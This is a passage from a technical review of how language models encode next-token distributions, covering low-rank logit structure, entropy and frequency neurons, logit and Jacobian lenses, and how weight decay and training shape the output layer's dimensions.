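If the matrix is close to low rank, a weighted sum of other rows should approximate the row for a given prompt. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text from OLMo-1b. They first found weights for 40,000 other prompts so that the weighted sum of their logits matched the target prompt's logits over 10,000 continuations. With logits for 50 tokens per continuation, the 40,000 weights had to fit 500,000 logits.

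To generate each token, they appended the text generated so far to each of the 40,000 beginnings and ran the model on all of them. They added up the logits with the same weights and sampled from the softmax of the sum. The model did not receive the target prompt at this stage.

The table gives the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, in nats, summed over 15 generated tokens. One version took the other beginnings from Wikipedia, like the targets. The second version shuffled the tokens of the beginnings, and of the continuations used to find the weights, into nonsense.

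| Method | Wikipedia beginnings | Nonsense beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Weighted sum, with weights fitted only to the first token | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| Normal generation from the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| Normal generation from an earlier checkpoint | 6.46 | 6.55 |

Even with nonsense beginnings, the weighted sum stayed closer to the model than an earlier checkpoint of the model did. The weights help explain this, because they still depend on the target prompt, and 40,000 weights can carry a lot of information. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different model could supply the weights, but they have not tested this. They found that the relationships between beginnings largely carried over from one trained model to another, so at least some of the structure seems to come from the text itself.

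In the exact case, they prove that a model whose matrix has rank r at every point in the text is equivalent to a much simpler machine. The machine stores r numbers, multiplies them at each new token by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and uses another matrix to compute the next logits from them.

The final vectors may still need more than r dimensions. After any one continuation, the logits lie near an r-dimensional subspace, but this subspace can differ between continuations, and together the subspaces could fill all d dimensions. Low rank over whole continuations is more informative about how much the model carries forward from the earlier text than about how it encodes the next token.

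### A measure based on predictions

A direct test of how many dimensions the output encoding needs is to remove some and see how the predictions change:

1. Choose a subspace of r dimensions.
2. For each context in a sample of text, keep the part of h that lies in the subspace and replace the rest with its average over the sample.
3. Apply W and softmax, and record the KL divergence from the original distribution and the increase in loss on the actual next token.
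4. Average both over the sample, and repeat for different values of r.

The smallest r that keeps the average change below the chosen tolerance then estimates the encoding's dimension. The KL divergence measures how closely the reduced model reproduces the original, while the change in loss measures whether its predictions got worse. Reducing W to rank r does nearly the same thing, but replaces the removed part with zero instead of its average.

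The result depends on which subspace is kept. An encoding is compact if at least one low-dimensional subspace is enough, so a curve for one choice of subspace gives only an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed. Common choices keep the directions with the largest singular values in W or those along which h varies most, but either can discard the directions that matter for the next-token distribution.

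Take four tokens with these rows in W: (3, 1) for "tea", (3, −1) for "coffee", and (−3, 0) for both "the" and "runs". Suppose a drink comes next in every context. The first entry of h is 2 or 4, the second is 0.5 or −0.5, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Entry of h | Distinguishes | Singular value of W | Share of logit variance | KL divergence if replaced with its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
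| First | drinks from other words | 6 | 98.6% | 0.00001 |
| Second | "tea" from "coffee" | 1.4 | 1.4% | 0.11 |

Replacing the first entry with its mean changes the logits a great deal, but "the" and "runs" have almost no probability either way. Replacing the second changes a 73% preference for one drink into an even split. Ranking the entries by singular value or variance would therefore discard the more important one. The ranking is wrong only for this text, because the first entry would be essential if "the" were a likely next token in some contexts.

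A small logit error guarantees a small change in the predictions. Golowich and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most half the summed squared change in the logits. For the second entry, that limit is 0.25, close to the actual value of 0.11. For the first entry, it is 18, more than a million times the actual value, so we can infer almost nothing about the change in predictions from a large logit error.

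### Small singular values in trained models

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether real models behave like this example. Let Δₜ be the change in the logit of token t. Xu compares two measures of such a change, both summed over all pairs of tokens s and t:

D = (1/V) Σ (Δₛ − Δₜ)²

F = ½ Σ pₛ pₜ (Δₛ − Δₜ)²

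D is the squared distance the logits move, ignoring any shift common to all of them, and it weights every pair of tokens equally. F approximates the KL divergence for small changes. It weights each pair by the tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few plausible tokens. F is a quarter of D when a change separates only two equally likely tokens, but it averages at most about four millionths of D when the change is spread at random over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

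Xu tested seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models from 2025, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Xu sorted the directions of W by singular value and divided them into 20 bands of equal size. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so each of its bands has about 205 directions. Xu then replaced the part of h in one band with its average and compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random subspaces.

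In every model, changes in the band with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes did, but on average they affected both the predictions and the loss several times as much. This seems to be because the band carries much of the difference between the model's leading candidates, like the second entry in the example. For a given logit distance, changes in most of the other bands had an effect on predictions within about a factor of two of that of random changes.

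The effect varied a lot between documents. The smallest band changed the predictions more than random directions did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. If a model uses these directions mainly in certain contexts, a test on a small or uniform sample of text could easily miss their importance.

This matters when we reduce the rank of W. Xu found that removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random directions, even though it changed the logits less. When Xu removed the directions with the least effect on predictions, the loss rose less than with random removal. A curve based on singular values would therefore make the encoding look less compact than it is.

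### Cutting a matrix and training a smaller one

Even with a good ranking, we can only choose among directions the model already has. Training a smaller matrix from the start can do much better, as a related experiment on GPT-2 small shows. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) studies translators, which are matrices that convert the stream at an earlier layer into a form the model's output layer can use.

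The experiment limited the rank of the learned correction that a translator adds to the original vector. Cutting a fully trained correction to its best 64 dimensions raised the KL divergence at the final layer by 54%, but a translator trained with a 64-dimensional correction came within 7% of the full one. The paper explains that two quite different matrices can produce nearly identical predictions, because they need to agree only on the vectors that occur in the model, and only in ways that affect its output.

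This does not show that 64 dimensions are enough for GPT-2's output, because the original vector still passes through the translator at full width. But it may explain why Godey and colleagues could train an output layer of rank 1,000 with little loss, even though the best approximation to W at that rank was already poor. Training a rank-limited layer on frozen vectors is probably the fairest of these tests, since training can find directions that no ranking of the original ones would produce.

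There is less evidence for recent models. Xu's results for Qwen3 show which 5% of the directions matter more than their singular values suggest, but removing one band at a time does not show how the damage accumulates as more dimensions are removed. None of the studies above covers a model as wide as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the threshold of 1,000 also applied to them, they would need only about 14% of their 7,168 output dimensions. But they could need considerably more, because their vocabularies are several times larger than Llama-7B's and better models may distinguish between likely tokens in ways that older ones did not.

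## Mechanisms found in trained models, and how far they are interpretable

Even an exact count of the output dimensions in a model like Kimi K3 would not tell us what any of them does. To find that out, researchers have taken trained models apart, and they can now describe what several neurons and directions do to the output. How much of the output code this explains depends on what "interpretable" means. Three tests seem reasonable:

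- Meaning: people can state what each part does, in a sentence or a short formula.
- Intervention: changing a part changes the output as that statement predicts.
- Coverage: together, the parts reproduce most of the next-token distribution, within a stated tolerance.

Passing only one of the three is easy. For example, h and W reproduce the distribution exactly, but the tens of millions of numbers in GPT-2 small's W are not an explanation. Gibson's hash code comes close to passing all three in a toy network, but there is no evidence of one in a language model.

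### Neurons that flatten the output

Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and a feed-forward part made of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the stream, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer only normalisation and W remain, so multiplying a last-layer neuron's vector by W gives its direct effect on the logits.

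In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied last-layer neurons whose weight vectors are long but hardly change the logits. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Training usually penalises large weights, so we would expect a long vector to shrink unless it does something useful.

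In GPT-2 small, the entropy neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 directions in the stream. These directions contribute very little to the output of W directly, because its singular values drop close to zero at around the 755th. The neurons still affect the output because they increase the norm of the stream vector, and normalisation then scales down all its components.

We can illustrate this by adding a third dimension, which W ignores, to the four-token example from the start. Suppose normalisation scales every vector to length √5, the length of (2, 1, 0). Without the neuron, (2, 1, 0) passes through unchanged, and so the logits don't change. If the neuron adds 3.87 to the third entry, the vector becomes twice as long, and normalisation halves it to (1, 0.5, 1.94). W ignores the third entry, so every logit is half its earlier value.

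| Token | Logit without neuron | Probability | Logit with neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3 | 71.8% | 1.5 | 54.8% |
| coffee | 2 | 26.4% | 1 | 33.3% |
| the | −2 | 0.5% | −1 | 4.5% |
| runs | −1 | 1.3% | −0.5 | 7.4% |

The entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.03 nats and the ranking stays the same. In general, if the part of the stream that W reads has length a and the part it ignores has length b, normalisation multiplies every logit by a/√(a² + b²), compared with a stream where b is zero. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, a number that divides all logits before the softmax during sampling. A neuron can also sharpen the output by cancelling some of the ignored part, which reduces b.

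Flattening hedges against a wrong prediction. The flatter distribution increases the loss from 0.33 to 0.60 if "tea" comes next, but reduces it from 4.33 to 2.60 if "runs" comes next. If those were the only two possibilities, flattening would reduce the average loss when "runs" came next more than about 13.5% of the time.

### Testing the entropy neurons

To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test with the normalisation factor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

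The same kind of neuron appears in other model families. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

One neuron in GPT-2 small lowers the model's confidence when it predicts repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, so that it could predict each repeated token with high confidence by copying. When they capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Attention heads known as induction heads partly cause the neuron to activate. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. When the researchers forced three of them to attend only to the first token of the text, as they tend to do when there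 is nothing to copy, the neuron's activation fell close to its level before the repeat.

Ordinary text shows the same pattern. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". The neuron is active there and reduces the loss. It slightly increases the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly.

The removal test in the previous section acts on h after normalisation, when the entropy neurons have already had their effect. Removing these dozen directions at that point would change almost nothing, so they don't count towards the dimension of the output encoding, even though the model uses them to set its confidence.

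It is unclear how common entropy neurons are in current models. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one trained with dropout, which randomly sets some entries to zero during training, and one without. The ten or so smallest singular values of W were much lower in the dropout version. Models trained without dropout may therefore have less room for entropy neurons, although the comparison doesn't rule them out.

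### Neurons that follow token frequency

When the context does little to narrow down the next token, a model can reasonably give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M tends to do this. The higher the entropy of its output distribution, the closer that distribution tends to be to the token frequencies in its training data (correlation −0.63 between entropy and KL divergence).

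They then looked for neurons that control this distance. The logarithms of all the token frequencies, minus their average, form a list of V numbers that we can treat as a direction in the space of logits. Adding a positive multiple of this direction to the logits shifts probability towards common tokens. If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "tea", adding 0.1 times the direction roughly doubles the odds of "the" against "tea", because 1,000 to the power of 0.1 is about 2, and subtracting the same amount roughly halves them.

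As before, they fixed each last-layer neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss. They then repeated this while keeping the logits' component along the frequency direction at its original value. For five neurons in Pythia 410M, the loss then changed substantially less, so these neurons work largely through that direction. GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B have similar neurons.

When the activation of one of the five neurons rises, the output moves closer to the token frequencies, even though the neuron's vector lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the frequencies means lowering the probability of common tokens.

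Entropy and frequency neurons both pass the test of meaning and largely pass the test of intervention, except for the unexplained share in Pythia and Gemma. They fall far short on coverage because they control only two numbers per context, the sharpness of the distribution and its tilt towards common tokens. A model that could control only those two numbers would always output the token-frequency distribution raised to some power, whatever the text was about. Stolfo and colleagues expect models to have other mechanisms for regulating confidence.

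### Average probabilities in the rows of W

A neuron can change all 50,000 logits at once, each by a suitable amount, only if the rows of W already differ in the right way. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) found that, along one common direction, each token's row encodes the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives the token across many contexts. On text like the training data, a good model's average probability for a token should be close to the token's frequency, so frequency neurons could use the same direction. This link is an inference, but it would explain how these neurons can adjust all the logits with a single vector.

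The derivation is short:

1. As in the proof of the rank theorem, a token's log-probability in a given context is w·h − log Z, where w is its row of W.
2. Averaging over contexts gives w·h̄ − c, where h̄ is the average final vector and c is the same for every token.
3. If the average of the logarithms is close to the logarithm of the average, then log p̄ ≈ w·h̄ − c, where p̄ is the token's average probability.

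Every step except the last holds for any softmax model, even an untrained one, so those steps don't reflect anything the model learned. The last step can fail badly. If a token has a probability of 50% in one context out of 1,000 and 0.0001% in the others, the log of its average probability is −7.6, but its average log-probability is −13.8. For a token with a probability of 0.05% in every context, both are −7.6.

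To measure how well the relationship holds, Cho and colleagues fitted a linear function of the rows to log average probabilities calculated from 8,192 Wikipedia passages. The fit explained 89% of the variance for GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, 88% for GPT-J and 86% for Pythia 2.8B. Fits to random numbers explained almost none. The output embeddings also begin to encode token frequencies very early in training, before the model's parameters are obviously converging.

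Cho and colleagues then used the fitted direction to change probabilities. If the fit is log p̄ ≈ a·w + b, where w is a token's row, then adding a vector δ to that row should multiply the token's average probability by r whenever a·δ = log r. Many choices of δ satisfy this, so they put most of the change into the few entries most strongly related to the average probability. They tested the method on ten random tokens, raising and lowering their probabilities by factors of up to 20.

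On text from books, which was not used for the fit, the result was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for GPT-2, 1.1 for GPT-J and 1.9 for GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 XL result is not very accurate, given that making no edit is off by a factor of 3 on average. The edits barely changed the relative probabilities of the other tokens.

The edit controls only the average change. It changes the logit by δ·h, and h varies with context, so the probability may rise by much more than r in one context and much less in another.

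Most entries of the rows have little relationship with average probability, so Cho and colleagues also tried setting entries to zero, starting with those that had the smallest weights in the fit. They report that removing more than 30% of the dimensions did not significantly change the output distribution or the generated text. In GPT-2 small, that would leave at most about 540 of 768. This is only an upper limit on how many dimensions the output needs, and probably a loose one. The ranking doesn't account for how well an entry separates "tea" from "coffee" in context, and Godey and colleagues' retrained output layer for Llama-7B needed a much smaller share of the dimensions.

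The log-linear encoding has a clear meaning, and the edits work roughly as predicted in two of the three models. But the 89% figure is the share of variance explained in average probabilities, not in the distribution for a particular context. For example, the average probability of "tea" across Wikipedia is of little use for predicting the next token after "She poured a cup of".

### Reading candidates from earlier layers

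To see where candidates such as "tea" come from, researchers often use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and W to the stream after an earlier layer, which produces a ranking of all tokens. The ranking is meaningful in late layers, where the stream already contains most of the final vector. In early layers, the stream may represent the same information along different directions, and the ranking is often nonsense.

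The lens shows that a model's top token is often in place well before the last layer. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what the remaining layers do. For each of the top five places in the ranking, they recorded the layer after which the token no longer changed. In one example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

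Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the top predictions tended to settle in order of rank. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, fixing the top token first, then the second, and so on. If so, this would partly explain how a model assembles its top-k set.

The tendency is weak, however. Lioubashevski and colleagues' measure of agreement averaged 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that about 59% of pairs of places settled in order, counting ties as out of order. The figure was about 54% in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, which they take as a sign that the order comes from the architecture.

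A simpler explanation is that some of the order follows from how rankings work. When a new token takes first place, the old one usually drops to second, so second place can hardly settle before first. Lower-ranked tokens also tend to have closer logits, so later layers can swap them more easily. Neither effect requires the model to choose its tokens one at a time.

As further evidence for separate tasks, they report that a simple classifier identified from the stream which place the model was working on 91% of the time, against 20% by chance. But it also reached 86% on the untrained model, where chance was 33%, so most of what it detects doesn't depend on training.

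The other is an intervention on pairs of nearby positions that have the same final top token, which settles much earlier in the layers at one position than at the other. They copied the stream from the early-settling position, at the layer where its top token had just settled, into the next layer at the late-settling position. The top token then usually settled immediately, but it almost never did when they copied from any earlier layer. They compare this to flipping a switch. But the right token already ranks first in the copied vector, and later layers kept it first in the original run. Copying the whole vector could therefore produce the same result even if there were no separate signal for the next task.

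Lioubashevski and colleagues also found that candidates that settle early are more likely to be correct. When the model's top token was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% if it had not settled before the last layer. The order of settling may therefore help in choosing among candidates. This order has a clear meaning, but the intervention doesn't isolate its cause. A ranking also omits the probabilities, so two distributions can have the same top five tokens in the same order when one gives the first token 95% and the other gives it 25%.

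### Directions for words the model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, replaces the logit lens with a method that also works in the middle layers. A small change to the stream at layer ℓ has an approximately linear effect on the final vectors at the same position and later ones, so a matrix can describe it. Averaging that matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one d-by-d matrix, J, per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the stream by J before applying normalisation and W. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the stream unchanged.

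Each row of WJ is a direction in the stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to output one particular token, now or later. There are V of these directions in d dimensions, so in the middle layers, too, the directions are in superposition: each token has its own direction but shares dimensions with other tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that are positive combinations of only a few such directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space has no fixed dimension in the sense of the previous sections. Each vector lies in a small subspace, usually of at most 25 dimensions, but that subspace changes with context, and in the middle layers the directions together spread over most of the stream.

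In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a typical position has about 25 of these directions active above chance. This holds from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. The directions explain a modest share of the variance in the stream, never more than 10% beyond what random directions would. A small share of variance can still matter a lot, as in the "tea" and "coffee" example in the previous section.

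The interventions are the strongest evidence. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with an equal amount of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts like this, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 ranked the answer matching the new word first 70% of the time after a swap, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time.

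To check that these directions are special, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried 6% to 7% of the variance. When the model was prompted to name something it was thinking of, swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept's word into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has published an explainer, *J-Space*, that repeats a small example on an open model.

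In the middle layers, the J-lens mostly reads out topics, intermediate results and words planned for later. In the last few layers, it switches to the next token.

In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens ranking of ten possible items typically correlated highly with their ranking in the output, and the correlation grew stronger in later layers. In some contexts, then, the J-lens shows the candidates' names and rough order before the output layer does, but it doesn't show their probabilities.

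Another experiment suggests that the model represents a set of candidates more easily when they are related. While the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had already read appeared among the top 25 J-lens readings in any middle layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. This would make sense if related tokens share directions, as Chang and McCallum found in the rows of W. The experiment doesn't show whether related tokens share part of a code at the output, because the measurements come from earlier layers.

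Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including producing fluent text and recalling simple facts. To test its role, Anthropic removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a range of middle layers. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions that need an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

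However, Gurnee and colleagues spared the directions of the ten tokens that the intact model ranked as most likely to come next, because they wanted to disrupt reasoning and not the output. The result therefore shows that ordinary prediction rarely depends on the other words in the J-space, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the spared directions to produce those ten tokens.

### Uncertainty inside the stream

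Entropy neurons change how uncertain the output looks, so it matters where a model's uncertainty is measured. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by what they measure. From earliest to latest in the model's processing, these are the updates that attention heads and feed-forward parts write into the stream, the stream itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of several sampled answers. Each one after the first can be computed from the one before it, though the last also needs a rule for which answers mean the same thing. Later measurements therefore can't contain more information about the model's state than earlier ones.

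Two examples from a small Qwen2.5 model illustrate the difference. On a maths question, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so its answers showed no uncertainty, but its internal vector lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the model spread its token probabilities over many wordings of the same view.

Output entropy is therefore ambiguous. An entropy of one nat could mean that several words fit equally well, or that the model favored one word and an entropy neuron flattened the distribution. The difference may still be recoverable from the exact probabilities, which determine h completely if W has full rank and no direction in h raises every logit equally. But W maps some directions in h to almost zero, so even a large change along them barely affects the probabilities and wouldn't be visible in a summary such as entropy.

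Many of the methods for reading the stream train a classifier on it to predict whether the answer will be correct. If the classifier succeeds, the stream contains that information, but the model may not use it to set its probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues' ablations are better evidence of use, because changing the neurons changed the output. Liang and colleagues note that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers have to judge these measurements by how well they predict something else, usually whether the answer is correct.

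### The weights within a set of candidates

None of these mechanisms explains how a model produces a whole top-k set with its relative probabilities. For ten candidates, the model has to select the right set and fix nine ratios between the probabilities. Entropy neurons scale all the log ratios by a common factor, while frequency neurons shift each log ratio by an amount that depends on how common its two tokens are. The J-lens can identify some of the candidates in advance, but no one has used it to reconstruct the distribution.

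In the four-token example, "tea" is 2.7 times as likely as "coffee". The entropy neuron reduces this ratio to 1.6. A frequency neuron would not change the ratio if the two words were equally common in text. We can explain how both neurons affect the ratio, but not why it starts at 2.7, or how the layers of a real model would make the two drinks more likely than every other token.

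## What pushes a model towards few dimensions or many

The encoding a model learns depends on what training rewards. Gibson suggested that training would favor using fewer dimensions even in a model wide enough for one per logit. The proposed reasons are limited space in the residual stream, weight decay, and the efficiency of letting similar tokens share directions. However, a narrow output layer seems to slow learning, which favors using more dimensions.

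### Competition for space in the stream

If a model reserves dimensions of the residual stream for logits, it can't use them to represent topic, grammar, facts and plans. Encoding the logits in fewer dimensions would leave more room for these.

One objection is that only W uses the final vector. Attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones, but each layer's attention operates on the stream as it stood before that layer, so no later position receives the final vector. The last layer could therefore fill all d dimensions with information about the next token without displacing information needed elsewhere.

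However, predictions usually build up over many layers. The logit-lens and J-lens results suggest that, until the last few layers, predictions share the residual stream with information that later positions may read. A prediction therefore has few dimensions available while it is forming and many more at the end. A model could store its candidate tokens compactly in the middle layers and spread them over more dimensions later.

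Information left over from early layers can affect the final logits. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. If W has full rank, a change to h in almost any direction changes some logit differences. For example, a leftover of size 5 along a direction where the entries of W are typically around 0.2 would shift logits by about 1, which changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of 2.7. The layers can cancel the leftover, or W can have tiny entries along that direction, as GPT-2 small's W does for about a dozen directions. The more directions W uses, the more the layers have to cancel, which favors a compact code, though it is unclear how strongly.

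### Weight decay and the sum of singular values

Developers usually train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When a model multiplies two weight matrices, the penalty favors products of low rank.

To see why, take a single entry w of W and a single entry h of the final vector, whose product must equal σ. The penalty ½(w² + h²) is smallest when w and h both equal √σ, which makes the penalty σ. Penalising the squares of the two factors therefore amounts to penalising their product, not its square.

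The same holds for matrices. If the final vectors of all contexts are the rows of a matrix H, the logits form the matrix L = HWᵀ. The smallest value of ½‖H‖² + ½‖W‖² over all such factorisations of L (where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries) is the sum of L's singular values, called the nuclear norm. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to restate the training problem. Minimising cross-entropy with a penalty on W and H is the same as minimising cross-entropy plus a multiple of the nuclear norm, among logit matrices of rank at most d.

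We can compare the two kinds of penalty on the earlier matrix of drinks and tools, whose two smallest singular values came only from half-point differences. This table fits the matrix by squared error, with a penalty strength of 0.1:

| Penalty | Singular values of the fit | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.59, 4.39, 0.02, 0.02 | 4 |
| On the squared entries of the product | 6.90, 3.99, 0.02, 0.02 | 4 |
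| On the squared entries of both factors | 7.49, 4.29, 0, 0 | 2 |

A penalty on the product divides every singular value by 1.1, without making any of them zero. A penalty on the factors, which is equivalent to a nuclear norm penalty on the product, subtracts 0.1 from each singular value and sets those below 0.1 to zero. The numbers would be different with cross-entropy, but the nuclear norm would still tend to remove directions that barely reduce the loss.

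In real models, the equivalence is only approximate:

- It treats every final vector as a free list of numbers that the penalty acts on directly. In a transformer, weight decay acts on the weights that compute h.
- Normalisation fixes the length of h, so the model can't balance the sizes of h and W as the identity assumes.
- Most developers use the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks weights separately from the gradient step, so its effect differs from that of a penalty in the loss.

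Even where the identity applies, a direction remains if it reduces the average loss enough to offset the penalty on its singular value. Weight decay is therefore most likely to remove distinctions that are rare or have little effect on the loss. The number of directions that remain depends on the training text.

### Tokens that follow the same contexts

Patterns in the training text push tokens towards sharing directions. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) starts with a simpler problem, in which the final vectors are fixed and gradient descent trains only W. In one example, "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" and "mother" might follow the context "She is excellent at her role as a" with different frequencies in the training text, while "run" and "and" never do.

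To match these frequencies, W must make the difference between the logits of any two tokens that occur equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If "doctor" is twice as common as "lawyer" here, its logit must be 0.69 higher. W must also give tokens that never occur a probability of zero. Softmax can only approach zero, so W keeps growing and the logits of those tokens fall further and further behind. Thrampoulidis proves that when the fixed vectors allow W to meet both requirements, the growing part of W settles into the direction that maximises the margin for a given size of W. The margin is the smallest gap between the logit of a token that occurs and the logit of one that doesn't.

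Zhao and colleagues let training choose the final vectors as well. They show that if d is at least V, and the penalty shrinks towards zero, the logits approach the form

L ≈ L_finite + R × L_growing

where R increases without limit. The finite part sets the ratios between tokens that occur. The growing part separates those tokens from the rest, and it depends only on which tokens follow each context, not on how often. Of all matrices that keep a gap of at least one, it has the smallest nuclear norm.

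For example, suppose the vocabulary is "tea", "coffee", "hammer" and "nail". One context about drinks continues with "tea" 80% of the time and "coffee" 20%, and another has the proportions reversed. Two contexts about tools have the same proportions for "hammer" and "nail". In the growing part, a token's logit is ½ if it occurs in that context and −½ if it doesn't. This matrix has rank one, because a single direction separates drinks from tools. The finite part adds or subtracts 0.69 to distinguish the two likely tokens, which requires one more direction for each pair.

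| R | Singular values of L | Cosine between rows for "tea" and "coffee" | Cosine between rows for "tea" and "hammer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10, 1.39, 1.39 | 0.57 | −0.78 |
| 20 | 40, 1.39, 1.39 | 0.87 | −0.94 |

As R grows, the rows for "tea" and "coffee" turn towards each other, because the two tokens follow the same contexts. The final vectors of the two drinks contexts also turn towards each other. One strong direction then encodes the difference between likely and unlikely tokens, while weak directions encode the preference between the likely ones. Similarly, Xu found that in trained models the directions with the smallest singular values in W had an outsized effect on predictions.

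To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories with 104 distinct tokens and about 400 distinct contexts until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The similarities between the rows of W, and between the final vectors, closely matched the theory's predictions. For a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories, they used a simpler rule, which predicts that two contexts have similar vectors if many of the same tokens follow both. Its predictions also matched well, although both comparisons were mostly visual.

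Sharing dimensions could also reduce the amount of data a model needs. Suppose a model has a direction for contexts where a drink comes next, and it has seen "cocoa" only a few times. Once the row for "cocoa" points along that direction, the word becomes plausible in thousands of contexts where it never appeared. A model could get the same benefit without a compact output if earlier layers computed a single "drink" feature and then wrote it into a separate dimension for each drink, but this would take more weights.

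The theory doesn't show a saving in dimensions either. It describes the limit in which a model has memorised its training text, so if "cocoa" never followed a given context, training pushes its probability there towards zero. Large language models see much of their text only once or a few times and never get close to this limit. Sharing can also prevent a model from singling out some pairs of words, as in Chang and McCallum's parallelogram.

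### Would spare room remove the incentive?

If a model were as wide as its vocabulary, competition for space at the output would mostly disappear, but the other two pressures would remain. The results on growing logits assume a width of at least V, which is enough for one dimension per logit. The four-layer transformer's rows also became similar, even though it had a width of 128 for only 104 tokens.

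Similar rows alone don't make an encoding compact, though. In the example with four tokens, L has rank 3 at every R, which is as many dimensions as an encoding with one per logit needs. Removing the two weak directions would turn every 80/20 split into 50/50 and raise the loss by 0.19 nats per token. The encoding is compact only if the weak directions are also few, and this theory gives little basis for predicting whether they are in real text.

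With some data, the same pressures favor one dimension per logit. Zhao and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which every possible set of k tokens follows some context. The rows of W then have equal length and spread as far apart as possible, which takes V − 1 dimensions and lets every logit move independently. Gibson's toy task is close to this case because it used random sets of k tokens. This suggests that Gibson's network learned a hash code because its stream was narrow, and that a wide enough stream might have let it give each token its own direction. Text falls somewhere in between, since only some sets of next tokens ever occur.

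A 2026 experiment with toy transformers is further evidence that models don't save space unless they have to. The transformers learned to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose output depends on a hidden state. The result of a simulated coin toss affected that state for a while and then stopped mattering. The experimenter expected the transformers to drop the result then, but it stayed in the residual stream long afterwards. Deleting it after it had stopped mattering didn't make the predictions less accurate, but deleting it earlier sharply increased the loss.

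Narrowing the stream did not make the transformers drop the result of a single coin either, probably because attention could recover it from earlier tokens. They dropped results only when a narrow stream had to hold many of them, starting with the oldest. The experiment concerns stored information, not the output code, so we can't infer from it how W would behave. But it is evidence against the assumption that training compresses whatever it can. If a model has more dimensions than it needs, a compact output code would have to come from weight decay or from the structure of the text.

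### How the error signal reaches the layers

The way models learn pushes them towards more dimensions. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights the opposite way. For cross-entropy, the gradient at each logit is the token's probability, minus one if that token came next. These gradients form a list g of V numbers, but the layers below W receive only Wᵀg, which has d numbers. Any part of g that is perpendicular to all d columns of W becomes zero in this multiplication.

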